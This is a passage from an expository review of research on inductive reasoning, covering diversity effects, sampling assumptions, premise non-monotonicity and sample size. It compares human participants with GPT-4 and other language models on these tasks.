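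Varied examples should usually raise the probability of "all mammals" by more than similar ones do. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019), Hayes, Navarro and colleagues work through a small example with six equally likely hypotheses about which animals produce a substance called leptine: all canines, all bears, all placental mammals, all kangaroos and their close relatives, all marsupials, or all mammals. If dogs and koalas both produce it, only "all mammals" fits, so its probability rises to 100%. (A real person would consider more hypotheses and so wouldn't be certain.) If dogs and wolves produce it, "all canines", "all placental mammals" and "all mammals" all fit.

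How strongly the dogs and wolves support "all mammals" depends on how somebody chose them. Under weak sampling, the choice had nothing to do with leptine, so the three remaining hypotheses are equally likely and "all mammals" has a probability of one in three. Under strong sampling, somebody picked two animals at random from a list of leptine producers. There are about 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal, so by the size principle a dog and a wolf are almost 20,000 times as likely to come from a list of canines as from a list of all mammals. The probability of "all mammals" then falls to about one in 20,000.

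Variety therefore helps under both assumptions, but more under strong sampling. The difference comes almost entirely from the similar pair, which is much weaker evidence for "all mammals" when it was drawn from the animals that have the property.

### Telling people how the examples were picked

Hayes and colleagues tested this prediction on 184 American adults. Everyone rated the same six arguments from 1 to 7. Three had varied premises (dogs, rats, whales → all mammals) and three had similar ones (rabbits, raccoons, squirrels → all mammals). The premises of the two kinds were equally typical on average, so typicality couldn't produce the effect. Half the participants read that the researchers had chosen the examples to show the variety of living things with the property. The other half read that a student had opened a book at random pages and noted the first three living things there.

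Overall, varied premises got an average rating of 5.08 and similar ones 4.48. As predicted, the gap was smaller, but still present, for people who had read about the student and the book. Those people also gave higher ratings on average, 5.23 against 4.33 for the others, which the Bayesian model also predicts. Individuals differed widely. Even among people who believed the examples had been deliberately chosen, about 30% showed little or no diversity effect.

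The two groups also saw different filler arguments, which weakens the experiment. The researchers gave the random-story group arguments such as chickens, condors, coconuts → all mammals, to make the story believable. Compared with these, almost any three mammals might look like good evidence, which could have raised the ratings and narrowed the gap without any reasoning about sampling. The researchers used both the story and the fillers because stories alone had worked less well in earlier studies.

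Since many earlier experiments found clear diversity effects without any such story, Hayes and colleagues suggest that most adults assume strong sampling unless told otherwise. Five-year-olds may not make this assumption. In a study that Hayes and colleagues cite, variety influenced adults whether an expert or a novice presented the examples, but it influenced five-year-olds only when the presenter was an expert.

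### When varied evidence is weaker

The argument for variety assumes that if only a few animals share a property, they are similar by the same measure used to judge how varied the examples are. This isn't always true. Han and colleagues mention a finding that people consider a property shared by fleas and butterflies stronger evidence that sparrows have it than a property shared by fleas and dogs. Fleas and dogs are the more varied pair, but fleas live on dogs, so a property might pass between them without reaching any other animal.

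People can be right about this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks the property might be an infection, and gives a 10% probability to all animals having it, 10% to only insects, 30% to only dogs and their fleas, and 50% to patterns that fit neither pair of examples. Learning that fleas and butterflies have it leaves "all animals" and "only insects", which are equally likely, so the probability that sparrows have it is 50%. Learning that fleas and dogs have it leaves "all animals" and "only dogs and their fleas", and the second is three times as likely, so the probability for sparrows is only 25%.

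People who know a lot about plants and animals can often think of such connections. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (1996), by Coley, Medin and colleagues, compares University of Michigan students with Itza' Maya people from the Guatemalan rainforest, who know the local animals very well. Each group sorted cards naming local mammals, and the researchers used that group's sorting to decide which pairs were varied. They then told participants, for example, that wolves and deer on an island have one disease and wolves and coyotes have another, and asked which disease all the other mammals there have. The students chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time. The Itza' participants chose it only 35% of the time, reliably less often than chance.

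The Itza' participants were willing to reason about imaginary diseases, and they answered questions about similarity and typicality as the students did. They also understood why a varied sample is useful. When the researchers asked how they would check several bags of corn by looking at only two cobs, they preferred to take the cobs from different bags.

Their explanations suggest they were thinking about how diseases spread. Given a disease of rats and mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels, one woman chose the first, because rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other. She said tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to bite them, so they were less likely to pass their disease on. As in the flea example, she thought of a special explanation for the varied pair.

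Knowledge of the subject doesn't always have this effect. Coley and colleagues also asked tree experts around Chicago which of two new diseases would affect more of the other kinds of tree, one found in white pines and weeping willows or one found in two species of birch. Across such questions, taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but park maintenance workers chose it only 27% of the time. Most maintenance workers picked the birch disease, often reasoning that birches are widely planted and catch diseases easily. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, later reported three reasoning tasks with the same three kinds of expert.

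The property in all these studies was a disease, which isn't really a blank property for people who remove sick trees for a living. The results therefore don't show that people ignore variety when they have nothing else to go on, but they do show that people can have good reasons to prefer the less varied pair. Hayes and colleagues list the United States, Belgium, Australia, China and Korea as places where adults have shown the diversity effect.

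### Children

Young children are a different kind of exception, because they usually know less than adults. Heit and Hahn describe a 1992 study in which five-year-olds were not sensitive to variety in animals, even when the experimenter emphasized it. Nine-year-olds were sensitive to it when the conclusion was about animals in general but not when it was about one species, such as rabbits. The study's researchers thought children hadn't fully developed the ability to think of a broader category and reason with it.

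Heit and Hahn suspected that the children didn't know enough about animals, so they used toys, clothes and other everyday things instead. For example, a child saw pictures of Jane playing with a china doll, a stuffed doll and a Cabbage Patch doll, and of Danielle playing with three Barbies. The child then had to say which girl a baby doll belonged to. The 64 children, aged five to eight, chose the owner of the varied set 74% of the time, before the experimenter drew any attention to variety.

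This points to missing knowledge more than a missing ability. *Children Prefer Diverse Samples For Inductive Reasoning In The Social Domain* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of 65 children aged five to seven. The children ignored variety when learning about animals, which the paper attributes to their beliefs about the particular category and property. Heit notes in his review that too much variety may not help adults either.

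### What GPT-4 and the participants did

Han and colleagues tested the diversity effect in the same experiment as similarity and typicality. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable preference in any domain. The other results were:

| Conclusion | Domain | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ("all mammals") | Mammals | preferred varied premises | no reliable preference |
| General | Birds | preferred varied premises | no reliable preference |
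| General | Vehicles | no reliable preference | preferred similar premises |
| Specific ("rabbits") | Mammals | no reliable preference | preferred similar premises |
| Specific | Birds | no reliable preference | no reliable preference |
| Specific | Vehicles | no reliable preference | no reliable preference |

GPT-4 and the participants agreed only on specific conclusions about birds and vehicles, where neither had a reliable preference. Where people had a preference, it was the opposite of the textbook effect.

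GPT-4's answers about animals look more like those of the nine-year-olds in the 1992 study, who also responded to variety only when the conclusion was general. The explanation offered for the children could also apply to GPT-4. "All mammals" names the category that the premises have to cover, whereas in lion, giraffe → rabbit the reasoner has to think of mammals unprompted. Adding a reminder that lions, giraffes and rabbits are all mammals could test this explanation. Without such a test, the resemblance may be a coincidence.

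### Why the human effect disappeared

Han and colleagues found no obvious fault in their design or their arguments. They suggest that the experiment as a whole was so varied that participants overlooked the variation within each pair. Participants made 66 rapid judgments about birds, mammals and vehicles, and a hippo and a hamster may not seem very different compared with a submarine and a robin. If the diversity effect is fragile, these conditions may have been enough to remove it.

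The experiment by Hayes and colleagues gives this some support. Their participants judged only 12 arguments, all about living things, and showed a clear effect. Hayes and colleagues recruited them through the same website, Amazon Mechanical Turk, so that source of participants can't be the whole problem. People's beliefs about how the examples were chosen may also have played a part. Someone who reads dozens of arguments about "property P" might guess that a computer picked the animals, and people who think the examples are random care less about variety.

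But both explanations predict a weak effect or none, whereas participants reliably preferred the similar premises in two of the six cases. Han and colleagues' controls for typicality and similarity may explain this better. The two arguments in each pair shared one premise and differed in the other. The researchers made sure that the premise found only in the varied argument was no more typical, or no more similar to the conclusion, than its counterpart in the other argument. This prevents a preference for typical premises from being mistaken for a diversity effect, but it can also lead people to prefer the similar premises. Someone who judged only by typicality would never have a reason to choose the varied argument and would sometimes have a reason to reject it. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by matching the average typicality of the two kinds of argument.

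If that happened, GPT-4's results for mammals and birds are more impressive, because it chose the varied premises even though the same factor favored the less varied ones. To test this directly, researchers could give new participants only the mammal arguments, with typicality matched, and check whether the effect returns.

### Like which humans?

GPT-4 agreed with the people in the 1990 study about general conclusions for mammals and birds, but disagreed with the people who answered the same questions it did. This counts as a failure if the goal is to replace survey participants with a model.

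The agreement with the earlier study is also less informative than it looks. Han and colleagues point out that GPT-4's training text probably included discussions of these effects, and perhaps the 1990 paper itself. They wrote most of their arguments for the experiment, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But a model that has read that varied evidence is stronger can apply the rule to animals it has never seen paired. The choice of prompt may also have increased the agreement, because the researchers selected GPT-4's prompt with the same statistical test they used to detect the effects. If they chose the prompt that produced the most predicted effects, this favored textbook answers.

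Comparing GPT-4 with experts, as Han and colleagues propose, wouldn't settle the matter either, because experts differ among themselves. A model that always preferred varied evidence about tree diseases would resemble taxonomists but differ sharply from maintenance workers, who also have years of experience with trees. To call a model "human-like" here, we would need to specify which people we mean and what they know about the property.

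GPT-4 was right to prefer varied examples in the general arguments about mammals and birds, because variety should count when the property is blank and the animals have no special connection. By that standard, it did better than the participants. The same preference would be a mistake for a disease that spreads by contact, and these results don't show whether GPT-4 would make that mistake.

### Varied examples in a prompt

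Almost all of this evidence is about living things. Hayes and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to artifacts or social groups. Han and colleagues tested only one kind of artifact, vehicles, and neither GPT-4 nor the human participants showed the effect for them.

Researchers have tested varied examples on newer models for a more practical reason. People often show a model how to do a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, and they want to know which ones to include. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares examples picked at random, for their similarity to the new question, for their variety, or for both similarity and variety. On one task, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 27% with eight random examples, 44% with varied ones, 76% with similar ones and 81% with examples chosen for both. On most of the other tasks, the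 four methods scored within two points of each other.

So varied examples can help a model do a task, although similar ones helped far more where the choice of examples mattered most. These results don't show whether the model regards varied evidence as stronger. A model could learn more from varied examples and still, when asked, rate hippo, rhino → mammal as highly as hippo, hamster → mammal.

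## Can an added example weaken a conclusion?

An added example usually strengthens a conclusion. People who know that sparrows and eagles have some property become more confident that all birds have it when they learn that hawks do too. This effect is called premise monotonicity. Han and colleagues found it in their participants for mammals, birds and vehicles.

In logic, adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid, but it can weaken an inductive argument. People judge some inductive arguments to be weaker even when the added premise is another positive example.

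### Outsiders and near-duplicates

Adding an example from outside the category can weaken an argument. Osherson and colleagues reported in 1990 that people found the argument "crows and peacocks have a property, so all birds have it" stronger than the same argument with rabbits added to the examples. Likewise, for a specific conclusion, adding orangutans weakens the argument that bees have a property because flies have it.

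An added example can also weaken a conclusion when it nearly duplicates one already given. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (2003), Medin, Coley and colleagues asked students to rate arguments from 1 to 9. American students gave an argument from brown bears to buffalo an average of 5.57, and 4.83 when the premises also included polar bears and grizzly bears. Australian students rated an argument from brown and polar bears to goats at 3.24, and at 1.88 when it also included black and grizzly bears.

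Padmanabhan and colleagues describe this effect with "all animals" as the conclusion, but Medin and colleagues tested conclusions about single species. The same logic should apply to a universal claim. Han and colleagues give the example of concluding that all mammals have a property because tigers have it, and concluding the same because tigers and lions have it. If all mammals have the property, it is a strange coincidence that both examples in the second argument are big cats.

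Across all nine comparisons of this kind, arguments with fewer premises had an average rating of 5.17, and arguments with more premises averaged 4.63. In two of the comparisons, the argument with more premises got the higher rating. For example, people were more willing to extend a property from violinists to drummers after hearing that cellists and double-bass players had it too. With so few ratings per comparison, these exceptions could be due to chance.

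### Three explanations

The similarity-coverage model explains well why an example from outside the category can weaken an argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flies have a similarity of 0.7 to bees and their average coverage of insects is 0.5. If similarity and coverage count equally, the argument from flies to bees has a strength of 0.6. Adding an orangutan leaves the similarity at 0.7, because the fly is still the closest match, but the premises now have to cover all animals. If their average coverage is only 0.2, the strength drops to 0.45. The model also predicts that the argument weakens only once. Adding a trout after the orangutan should strengthen it again, because the category is already "animals" and a trout helps to cover it.

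Adding more bears doesn't widen the category, though, so the model can't explain why it weakens an argument. Medin and colleagues proposed relevance theory to explain such cases. They drew on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, in which information is more relevant the more it changes what someone believes and the less effort it takes to process. In induction, people assume the premises are informative and ask why they are hearing about these animals and not others. Told that skunks have property X, they might link it to stripes if the conclusion is about zebras, or to smell if it is about onions.

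Extra premises can make it clear which property the examples share. If three examples are all bears, the obvious shared property is being a bear, which doesn't apply to buffalo. The students' written explanations support this: 57% mentioned the property the premises shared when the argument included the extra premises, compared with 9% without them.

A similar prediction about causes failed. Medin and colleagues expected humans, mosquitoes → oaks to seem weaker than humans → oaks, because mosquitoes could pass something to humans but not to trees. But overall, the longer arguments of this type got higher ratings, 4.19 against 3.79. Only 20% of explanations mentioned the causal link, so perhaps most students didn't think of it. That explanation is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the theory, because it is hard to predict which link people will notice and easy to find one afterwards.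 Medin and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity.

The third explanation, which Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016) argue for in *Leaping to conclusions*, is that people assume the examples come from someone who is trying to be helpful. A helpful person who knew that many species had the property would have mentioned an animal other than a bear, so the choice of a second bear is evidence that only bears have it. Han and colleagues explain the rabbit the same way, since someone making a case about birds would have no reason to mention rabbits.

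This account overlaps with relevance theory but makes a sharper prediction. If people believe that nobody chose the examples, adding a second bear should no longer weaken the argument. The similarity-coverage model doesn't include such beliefs, so it predicts that they make no difference. Medin and colleagues had suggested a similar test, in which participants would believe that the premises were part of an alphabetical list.

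### Changing who picked the second bear

Ransom and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 538 adults. Participants learned, for example, that grizzly bears produce a hormone called TH-L2, and rated on a slider how likely it was that lions do too. Then they learned that black bears also produce it and rated lions again. The researchers measured the change in the rating, so a drop meant the added example had weakened the conclusion.

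Some participants read that earlier players of the game had supplied the second fact and had tried to pick a helpful example. Others picked a card from a face-down deck, and the card revealed whether some animal had the property. To make each story more believable, the researchers added filler questions that resembled practice. In the helpful version, the extra example in these questions was always positive and sensible, such as hawks after eagles. In the random version, some extra examples were negative and seemed arbitrary, such as tortoises not having a certain eye feature. Two other groups each saw one of the two sets of filler questions but read nothing about how the examples had been chosen.

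The table gives the average change in points on a 100-point scale. The animal added second is in italics.

| Story and fillers | grizzly bear, *black bear* → lion | tiger, *lion* → ferret | orangutan, *chimpanzee* → gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful player, sensible fillers | −7.9 | −7.3 | +9.0 |
| No story, sensible fillers | −5.4 | −5.4 | +9.6 |
| No story, random fillers | −1.2 | −2.6 | +9.3 |
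| Random card, random fillers | +3.8 | +3.1 | +11.1 |

Adding the chimpanzee strengthened the conclusion about gorillas in every group, as it should. Chimpanzees and orangutans suggest "apes", which includes gorillas, so it hardly matters who picked the examples. Adding the black bear weakened the conclusion about lions when a helpful player had picked the bear, but strengthened it when the bear came from a random card. For ferrets, the evidence that the conclusion grew stronger in the random-card group was weak, and the statistical analysis slightly favored no change.

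By the end, 78% of the random-card group thought that lions produce the hormone, compared with 37% of the helpful-player group. These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because the groups' average final ratings were 62 and 44, on either side of the midpoint, so a moderate shift was enough to move many people from "false" to "true". The random-card group's ratings were also about five points higher before hearing about black bears.

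In Fernbach's study, extra premises strengthened the arguments regardless of what participants believed about sampling. Ransom and colleagues suspect that his stories weren't convincing enough without matching fillers. Among their own participants, even random-looking fillers left the average change slightly below zero when there was no story, and only the story and fillers together produced a rise. This fits Hayes and colleagues' suggestion that most adults assume strong sampling by default.

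### How much should a second bear count?

The calculation behind the helpful-informant account uses the size principle. In a hypothetical game with 14 animals, six are predators, and two of those are bears. After learning that grizzly bears have a hormone, a player thinks it equally likely that only bears have it or that all six predators do. Lions are predators, so the player gives them a 50% chance of having it.

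Now the player hears that black bears have the hormone too. If someone drew this example at random from the animals with the hormone, allowing repeats, black bears would come up one time in two under "bears only" and one time in six under "all predators". The odds become 3 to 1 in favor of "bears only", and the probability that lions have the hormone falls to 25%. If someone instead drew a card from all 14 animals, black bears would come up one time in 14 under either hypothesis, and the probability for lions would stay at 50%. It would rise a little if the player were also considering "grizzly bears only", because the second example would rule that hypothesis out.

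People may be unsure which of these happened. Ransom and colleagues handle this with a number θ, the probability that the example came from the animals that have the property. If a hypothesis includes *h* animals out of *N* and fits the example, the likelihood of the example is

θ/h + (1 − θ)/N

A θ of 1 means strong sampling, and a θ of 0 means weak sampling. The best-fitting values of θ were 0.31 for the group with the helpful player, 0.22 and 0.11 for the groups with no story, and 0 for the random-card group. In the imaginary game, a θ of 0.31 would reduce the probability for lions to about 33%.

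So even the people who read about a helpful player behaved as though a random draw was more likely than not. The numbers shouldn't be taken too literally, since the researchers chose them to fit the same ratings. A helpful player would also choose an example that showed how far the property extends, rather than draw at random from the animals that have it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would respond the same way to a random draw from those animals.

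### Models and the longer argument

In their first experiment, Han and colleagues tested premise monotonicity by adding an example from the same category to an argument, and non-monotonicity by adding one from outside it. The outside examples were reptiles for mammals, insects for birds and tools for vehicles. The table shows whether each model and the participants reliably favored the longer or the shorter argument. Where a domain isn't listed, there was no reliable preference.

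| Added example | Conclusion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, chat version | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | General | longer for mammals, vehicles | longer for all three | longer for all three | longer for all three |
| Same category | Specific | none | longer for all three | longer for all three | longer for birds |
| Outsider | General | longer for mammals | longer for vehicles | shorter for mammals, birds | shorter for all three |
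| Outsider | Specific | none | longer for all three | longer for all three | shorter for birds, vehicles |

When the added example came from outside the category and the conclusion was general, GPT-4 matched the human preference in every domain except vehicles. When the conclusion was specific, GPT-4 strongly preferred the longer argument in every domain, while people preferred the shorter one for birds and vehicles and had no clear preference for mammals. The result for mammals may differ because a reptile is less of an outsider among mammals than an insect is among birds.

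This was the clearest disagreement between GPT-4 and people in the experiment. It also makes GPT-4's success on premise monotonicity less impressive, because a system that always chose the argument with more facts would pass all six monotonicity tests, as GPT-4 did, without understanding anything about categories. Across the twelve tests in the table, GPT-4 favored the longer argument nine times and the shorter one twice, while people favored the longer one four times and the shorter one five times.

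GPT-4 wasn't only counting facts, however, or it would also have chosen the longer argument with the rabbit. Its explanation there was that rabbits aren't birds, so the fact about them was irrelevant. Its choice matched the human one, but the reason is questionable, because an irrelevant fact should leave the two arguments equally strong. With the orangutan, its explanation was that two different animals having the property made it more likely that bees had it too.

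A model would give both answers if it counted only the examples that belong to the category in the conclusion. For a conclusion about all birds, it would count crows and peacocks but ignore rabbits. Neither flies nor orangutans are bees, so for a conclusion about bees, this rule gives no reason to count one and ignore the other. The rule is a guess based on two explanations, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

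Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the argument about bears and buffalo. It judged the version with three bears slightly stronger, explaining that this version showed the property in a wider range of animals. People judge that version weaker because three kinds of bear are such a narrow range. This was only one answer to one prompt, but it suggests that GPT-4's difficulty wasn't limited to outsiders.

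The researchers concluded that GPT-4 may fail to reason about how the premises were chosen. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never varied that information for the model. A better test would give it both stories from the hormone experiment. A model that considers where examples come from should lower its rating for lions when a helpful player picks the black bear, but not when the choice is determined by a card. A model that simply treats more examples as stronger evidence should raise its rating in both cases. The GPT-4 result is from 2023, and newer models could answer differently.

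### Is the human pattern a mistake?

Whether adding a near-duplicate example weakens a conclusion depends on where the examples came from. In conversation, people choose examples to make a point. If a zoologist wants to convince someone that a hormone is widespread and mentions only bears, the listener has good reason to doubt the claim. Lowering the rating for lions is then correct, and a model that raises it fails to account for part of the evidence.

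Now suppose the zoologist works at a bear sanctuary and tested every animal there. The results would be about bears no matter how widespread the hormone was, so a second bear should leave the probability for lions unchanged or raise it slightly. Someone who lowered it would be mistakenly treating the choice of bears as a hint, when bears were the only animals available. Ransom and colleagues showed that people can avoid this mistake when the random selection is obvious, but in ordinary life it often isn't.

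The outsiders are less clear-cut, because an orangutan can strengthen or weaken the case for bees even when nobody chose it. Suppose that someone who knows only that flies have a property considers these possibilities:

| Which animals have the property | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| All insects and no other animals | 40% | 40% |
| All animals | 20% | 20% |
| Flies only | 30% | 20% |
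| An odd mixture that includes flies and orangutans but not bees | 10% | 20% |
| Probability for bees | 60% | 60% |

Learning that orangutans have the property eliminates "all insects" and "flies only". For the first person, this leaves "all animals" at 20% and the odd mixture at 10%, so the probability for bees rises to 67%. For the second person, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the probability for bees falls to 50%. The two people differ only in how plausible they initially found an odd mixture.

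If the examples came from the animals that have the property, the odd mixture would gain more support because it includes fewer animals than "all animals". That makes a drop more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The same applies to the rabbit, because it rules out the possibility that all birds and only birds have the property.

GPT-4's preference for the longer argument about bees therefore differs from the human answer but isn't clearly wrong. It could be the better answer in that experiment, because a computer program had chosen the outsiders at random. The participants didn't know this, and their instructions didn't cover how to interpret the choice of examples. If they assumed that a helpful person had picked the animals, as would be sensible in a conversation, they were mistaken.

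## Do models take account of how many examples there are and how they were picked?

The number of examples people want before they generalize depends on the property. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 psychology students to imagine exploring an island and coming across 1, 3 or 20 examples of a new bird, tribe or element, including the imaginary Barratos tribe and element floridium. All the examples in a sample shared a property, and the students estimated what percentage of the whole group had it. Each student saw only one sample size, so none could notice that the size varied.

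The most common estimate was that 100% of floridium conducts electricity, even after a single example. The most common estimates for its green flame and the tribesmen's skin color were also 100% after one example. Students' estimates for obesity, by contrast, were reliably higher when they met more obese tribesmen, but estimates after 20 obese men were still less extreme than those after one piece of floridium.

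The researchers also asked the students for their reasons. Some said members of the group would be alike in this respect, and others said they would vary. The table leaves out students who gave other reasons, and the estimates are averages across all three sample sizes.

| Property | Said members are alike | Their average estimate | Said members vary | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
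| Tribesmen's obesity | 5 students | 79% | 31 students | 53% |
| Bird's color | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Bird's nesting tree | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Tribesmen's skin color | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Element's conductivity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |

Students mostly expected obesity to vary and conductivity not to, and those who expected variation gave lower estimates for every property. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about obesity or the birds, where variation seemed likely.

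### Why one example can be enough

A short calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a tribe has 100 men, and a visitor has no idea how common obesity is there, so every number of obese men from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. The visitor then meets *n* men at random, and all of them are obese. The probability that the next man is obese is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the probability that all 100 are obese is (*n* + 1)/101.

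| Obese men met | Probability that the next man is obese | Probability that all 100 are obese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 4% |
| 20 | 95% | 21% |

If the visitor knew that either all the men were obese or none were, both probabilities would be 100% after the first man. Most people believe something like this about the conductivity of an element, so one example is enough and further examples add nothing.

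The table also shows that after seeing 20 obese men, the visitor should expect the next one to be obese but still doubt that every man is. Nisbett and colleagues asked only for percentages, so their results don't show how readily the students would have accepted the universal claim "all Barratos men are obese".

Beliefs about variation also affect how people generalize about each other. In an earlier experiment that Nisbett and colleagues describe, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a student make a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and guessed what 100 others had chosen. They generalized more from a student at the other university than from one at their own, presumably because they knew how much their fellow students differed. Nisbett and colleagues found a difference of about the same size at the University of Michigan, but the statistical evidence was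 weaker because they tested fewer students. Students generalized more when they were first asked to list the most common majors and backgrounds at the university, which drew attention to what its students had in common.

### The hospital problem

These results seem to conflict with one of the best-known findings about human judgment. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked students about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of the babies born were boys. The question was which hospital recorded more such days.

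The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital should record about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25. Of the 95 students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller.

Tversky and Kahneman also described an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one color and one third are another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and someone else draws 12 red and 8 white. The second sample is stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red. Every red ball doubles the odds that it is, and every white ball halves them. The first sample has three more red balls than white, which gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, while the second has four more, which gives 16 to 1. Yet most people think the first sample is much stronger evidence,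 since 80% of its balls are red. People also tend to underestimate how strong both samples are.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people lack the basic statistical intuition that sample size matters, while Nisbett and colleagues thought people have it but apply it selectively. It sounds odd for someone with three grandchildren to be baffled that they are all boys, since that could easily be chance, but the same reaction makes sense with nine. Children seem to have a similar intuition. In a study by Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, a seven-year-old knew that a spinning pointer was more likely to miss one of its colors in ten spins than in twenty.

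Nisbett and colleagues suggested that the figure of 60% in the hospital problem leads people to compare it with 50%, which gives the same result for both hospitals. People may also have little experience of samples of 15 to 45. The island questions had neither problem and were also simpler, because the students only needed to feel that 20 examples are better than one. The hospital problem requires reasoning in the other direction, from a known population to the samples it produces.

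The urn problem is harder because the larger sample has the less impressive percentage. On the island, every example had the property, so the percentage was always 100% and only the number of examples changed. Someone who judged mainly by percentages, and considered the number of examples only when the percentages were equal, would do well on the island problem and badly on the urn problem.

### People and random samples

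People's reactions to how examples were picked can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. Nisbett and colleagues told 157 students about David, who was choosing between a small college and an Ivy League university. His friends at the college loved it, and his friends at the university had many complaints. David visited each for a day and liked only the university. Of the students who heard only this, 74% said he should go to the university. Other students also read that David had listed everything he might see at both places and chosen what to visit by blindly dropping a pencil on the lists. Only 56% of them recommended the university.

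A random selection is better evidence than an ordinary visit, so it should have made students more willing to trust David's impressions. Instead, it apparently reminded them how little anyone can learn in a day, even though that is equally true of an ordinary visit. When students could compare the two versions of the story, they generally rated the random selection as better evidence.

People can recognize a better sample and still use it badly, so a comparison with models needs to distinguish between noticing how many examples there are, noticing how they were picked, and drawing the right conclusion from either.

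### The hospital problem with language models

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave a version of the hospital problem to three chatbots. GPT-4 correctly chose the smaller hospital. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard both chose the larger one, with the explanation that it had a bigger sample. The paper describes this mistake as human-like, but the usual human mistake is to think that the hospitals would be about equal, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did.

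Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten questions on which people often form mistaken beliefs, including one about sample size. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. The most advanced large models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time also gave mostly correct answers. All these models are now well out of date.

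People usually get this kind of question wrong, so models have become less like people as they have improved. But these questions are among the most famous in psychology, and a model could have learned the answers from textbooks. A model that correctly picks the smaller hospital might still fail to take account of the number of examples when the question isn't about statistics. The number game is a better test because the number of examples matters but nothing in the question draws attention to it.

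### How people play the number game

In the number game introduced earlier, a computer program prints numbers that follow a hidden rule. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) gives some examples. If the program has printed only 60, there is little evidence of what the rule is. If it has printed 60, 80, 10 and 30, it seems to print multiples of 10, so 20 is likely and 53 isn't. If it has printed 60, 52, 57 and 55, it seems to print numbers in that range, so 53 is likely and 20 isn't.

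People therefore use both mathematical rules and nearness, and four examples can be enough to make one explanation stand out. But people don't always choose the explanation that a Bayesian model favors. After 66 and 78, the standard model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" 5%. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so by the size principle the two examples favor "multiples of 6" by about 10 to 1. People leaned towards "even numbers" and mostly overlooked "multiples of 6" or found it less convincing.

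Lake and colleagues studied these differences by training a small neural network to imitate the Bayesian model and then training it further on people's answers. On number sets the network hadn't seen, its answers correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. The network did better partly because it gave more weight to simple properties, such as being even or ending in a particular digit. That seems reasonable, since players can see at once that 66 and 78 are even but may have to work out that both are multiples of 6.

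A language model could therefore differ from people here by following the size principle more closely than they do, which would make its answer better by the Bayesian standard but less like a human's.

### Five models that said yes too often

Padmanabhan and colleagues used their yes-or-no version of the game, which asks about one number at a time, to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three smaller models with published weights (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They compared the models with 606 people who had played the same game for an earlier study. Each set of examples contained one to four numbers printed by the program. The researchers kept the 146 sets that fitted at least two of their 33 possible rules, because with fewer there would be no narrower rule to prefer.

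For each set of examples, the researchers checked which rule best matched the pattern of yes answers, and whether the narrowest rule was the best match more often as the number of examples grew. It was for people, who strongly favored "ends in 3" over "odd" after seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, for example. The models mostly showed no such trend, and most did about as well as a system that answered at random or always said yes. GPT-4o, however, improved a little with three or four examples.

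The main reason was that the models said yes to most numbers. Llama 3 8B said yes 85% of the time, and people only 24%. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a system that always says yes will seem to prefer broad rules even if it isn't considering rules at all. The researchers scored how well each rule matched the yes answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

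Precision is the share of yes answers that fit the rule, and recall is the share of numbers fitting the rule that got a yes. A system that answers yes to all 100 numbers has a recall of 1 for every rule. Its precision is 0.5 for "even numbers" but only 0.07 for "powers of 2", of which there are only seven. Its F1 scores are therefore 0.67 and 0.13, so it seems to have chosen the broader rule. Llama may have been doing little more than answering yes to everything. Either way, the extra examples should have made it more selective, but they didn't.

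Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure. GPT-4o was almost always right about whether a number had a given property, such as being even, although Mistral 7B often got this wrong. Another version of the game used 500 well-known cities. All five models knew the cities fairly well, but with the ordinary question they still didn't reliably narrow the rule. After seeing Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, a model should prefer "cities in Europe" to "cities in the northern hemisphere". No people played this version, so it tests the models against the size principle but not against human answers.

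### Spelling out the properties

The results changed when Padmanabhan and colleagues listed the properties of each number before asking the question. For example, they told the model that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. GPT-4o then narrowed the rule much as people did, and narrowed it more as the number of examples grew. The other models improved less consistently. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved more with cities than with numbers, and Gemma 2 9B showed no clear pattern.

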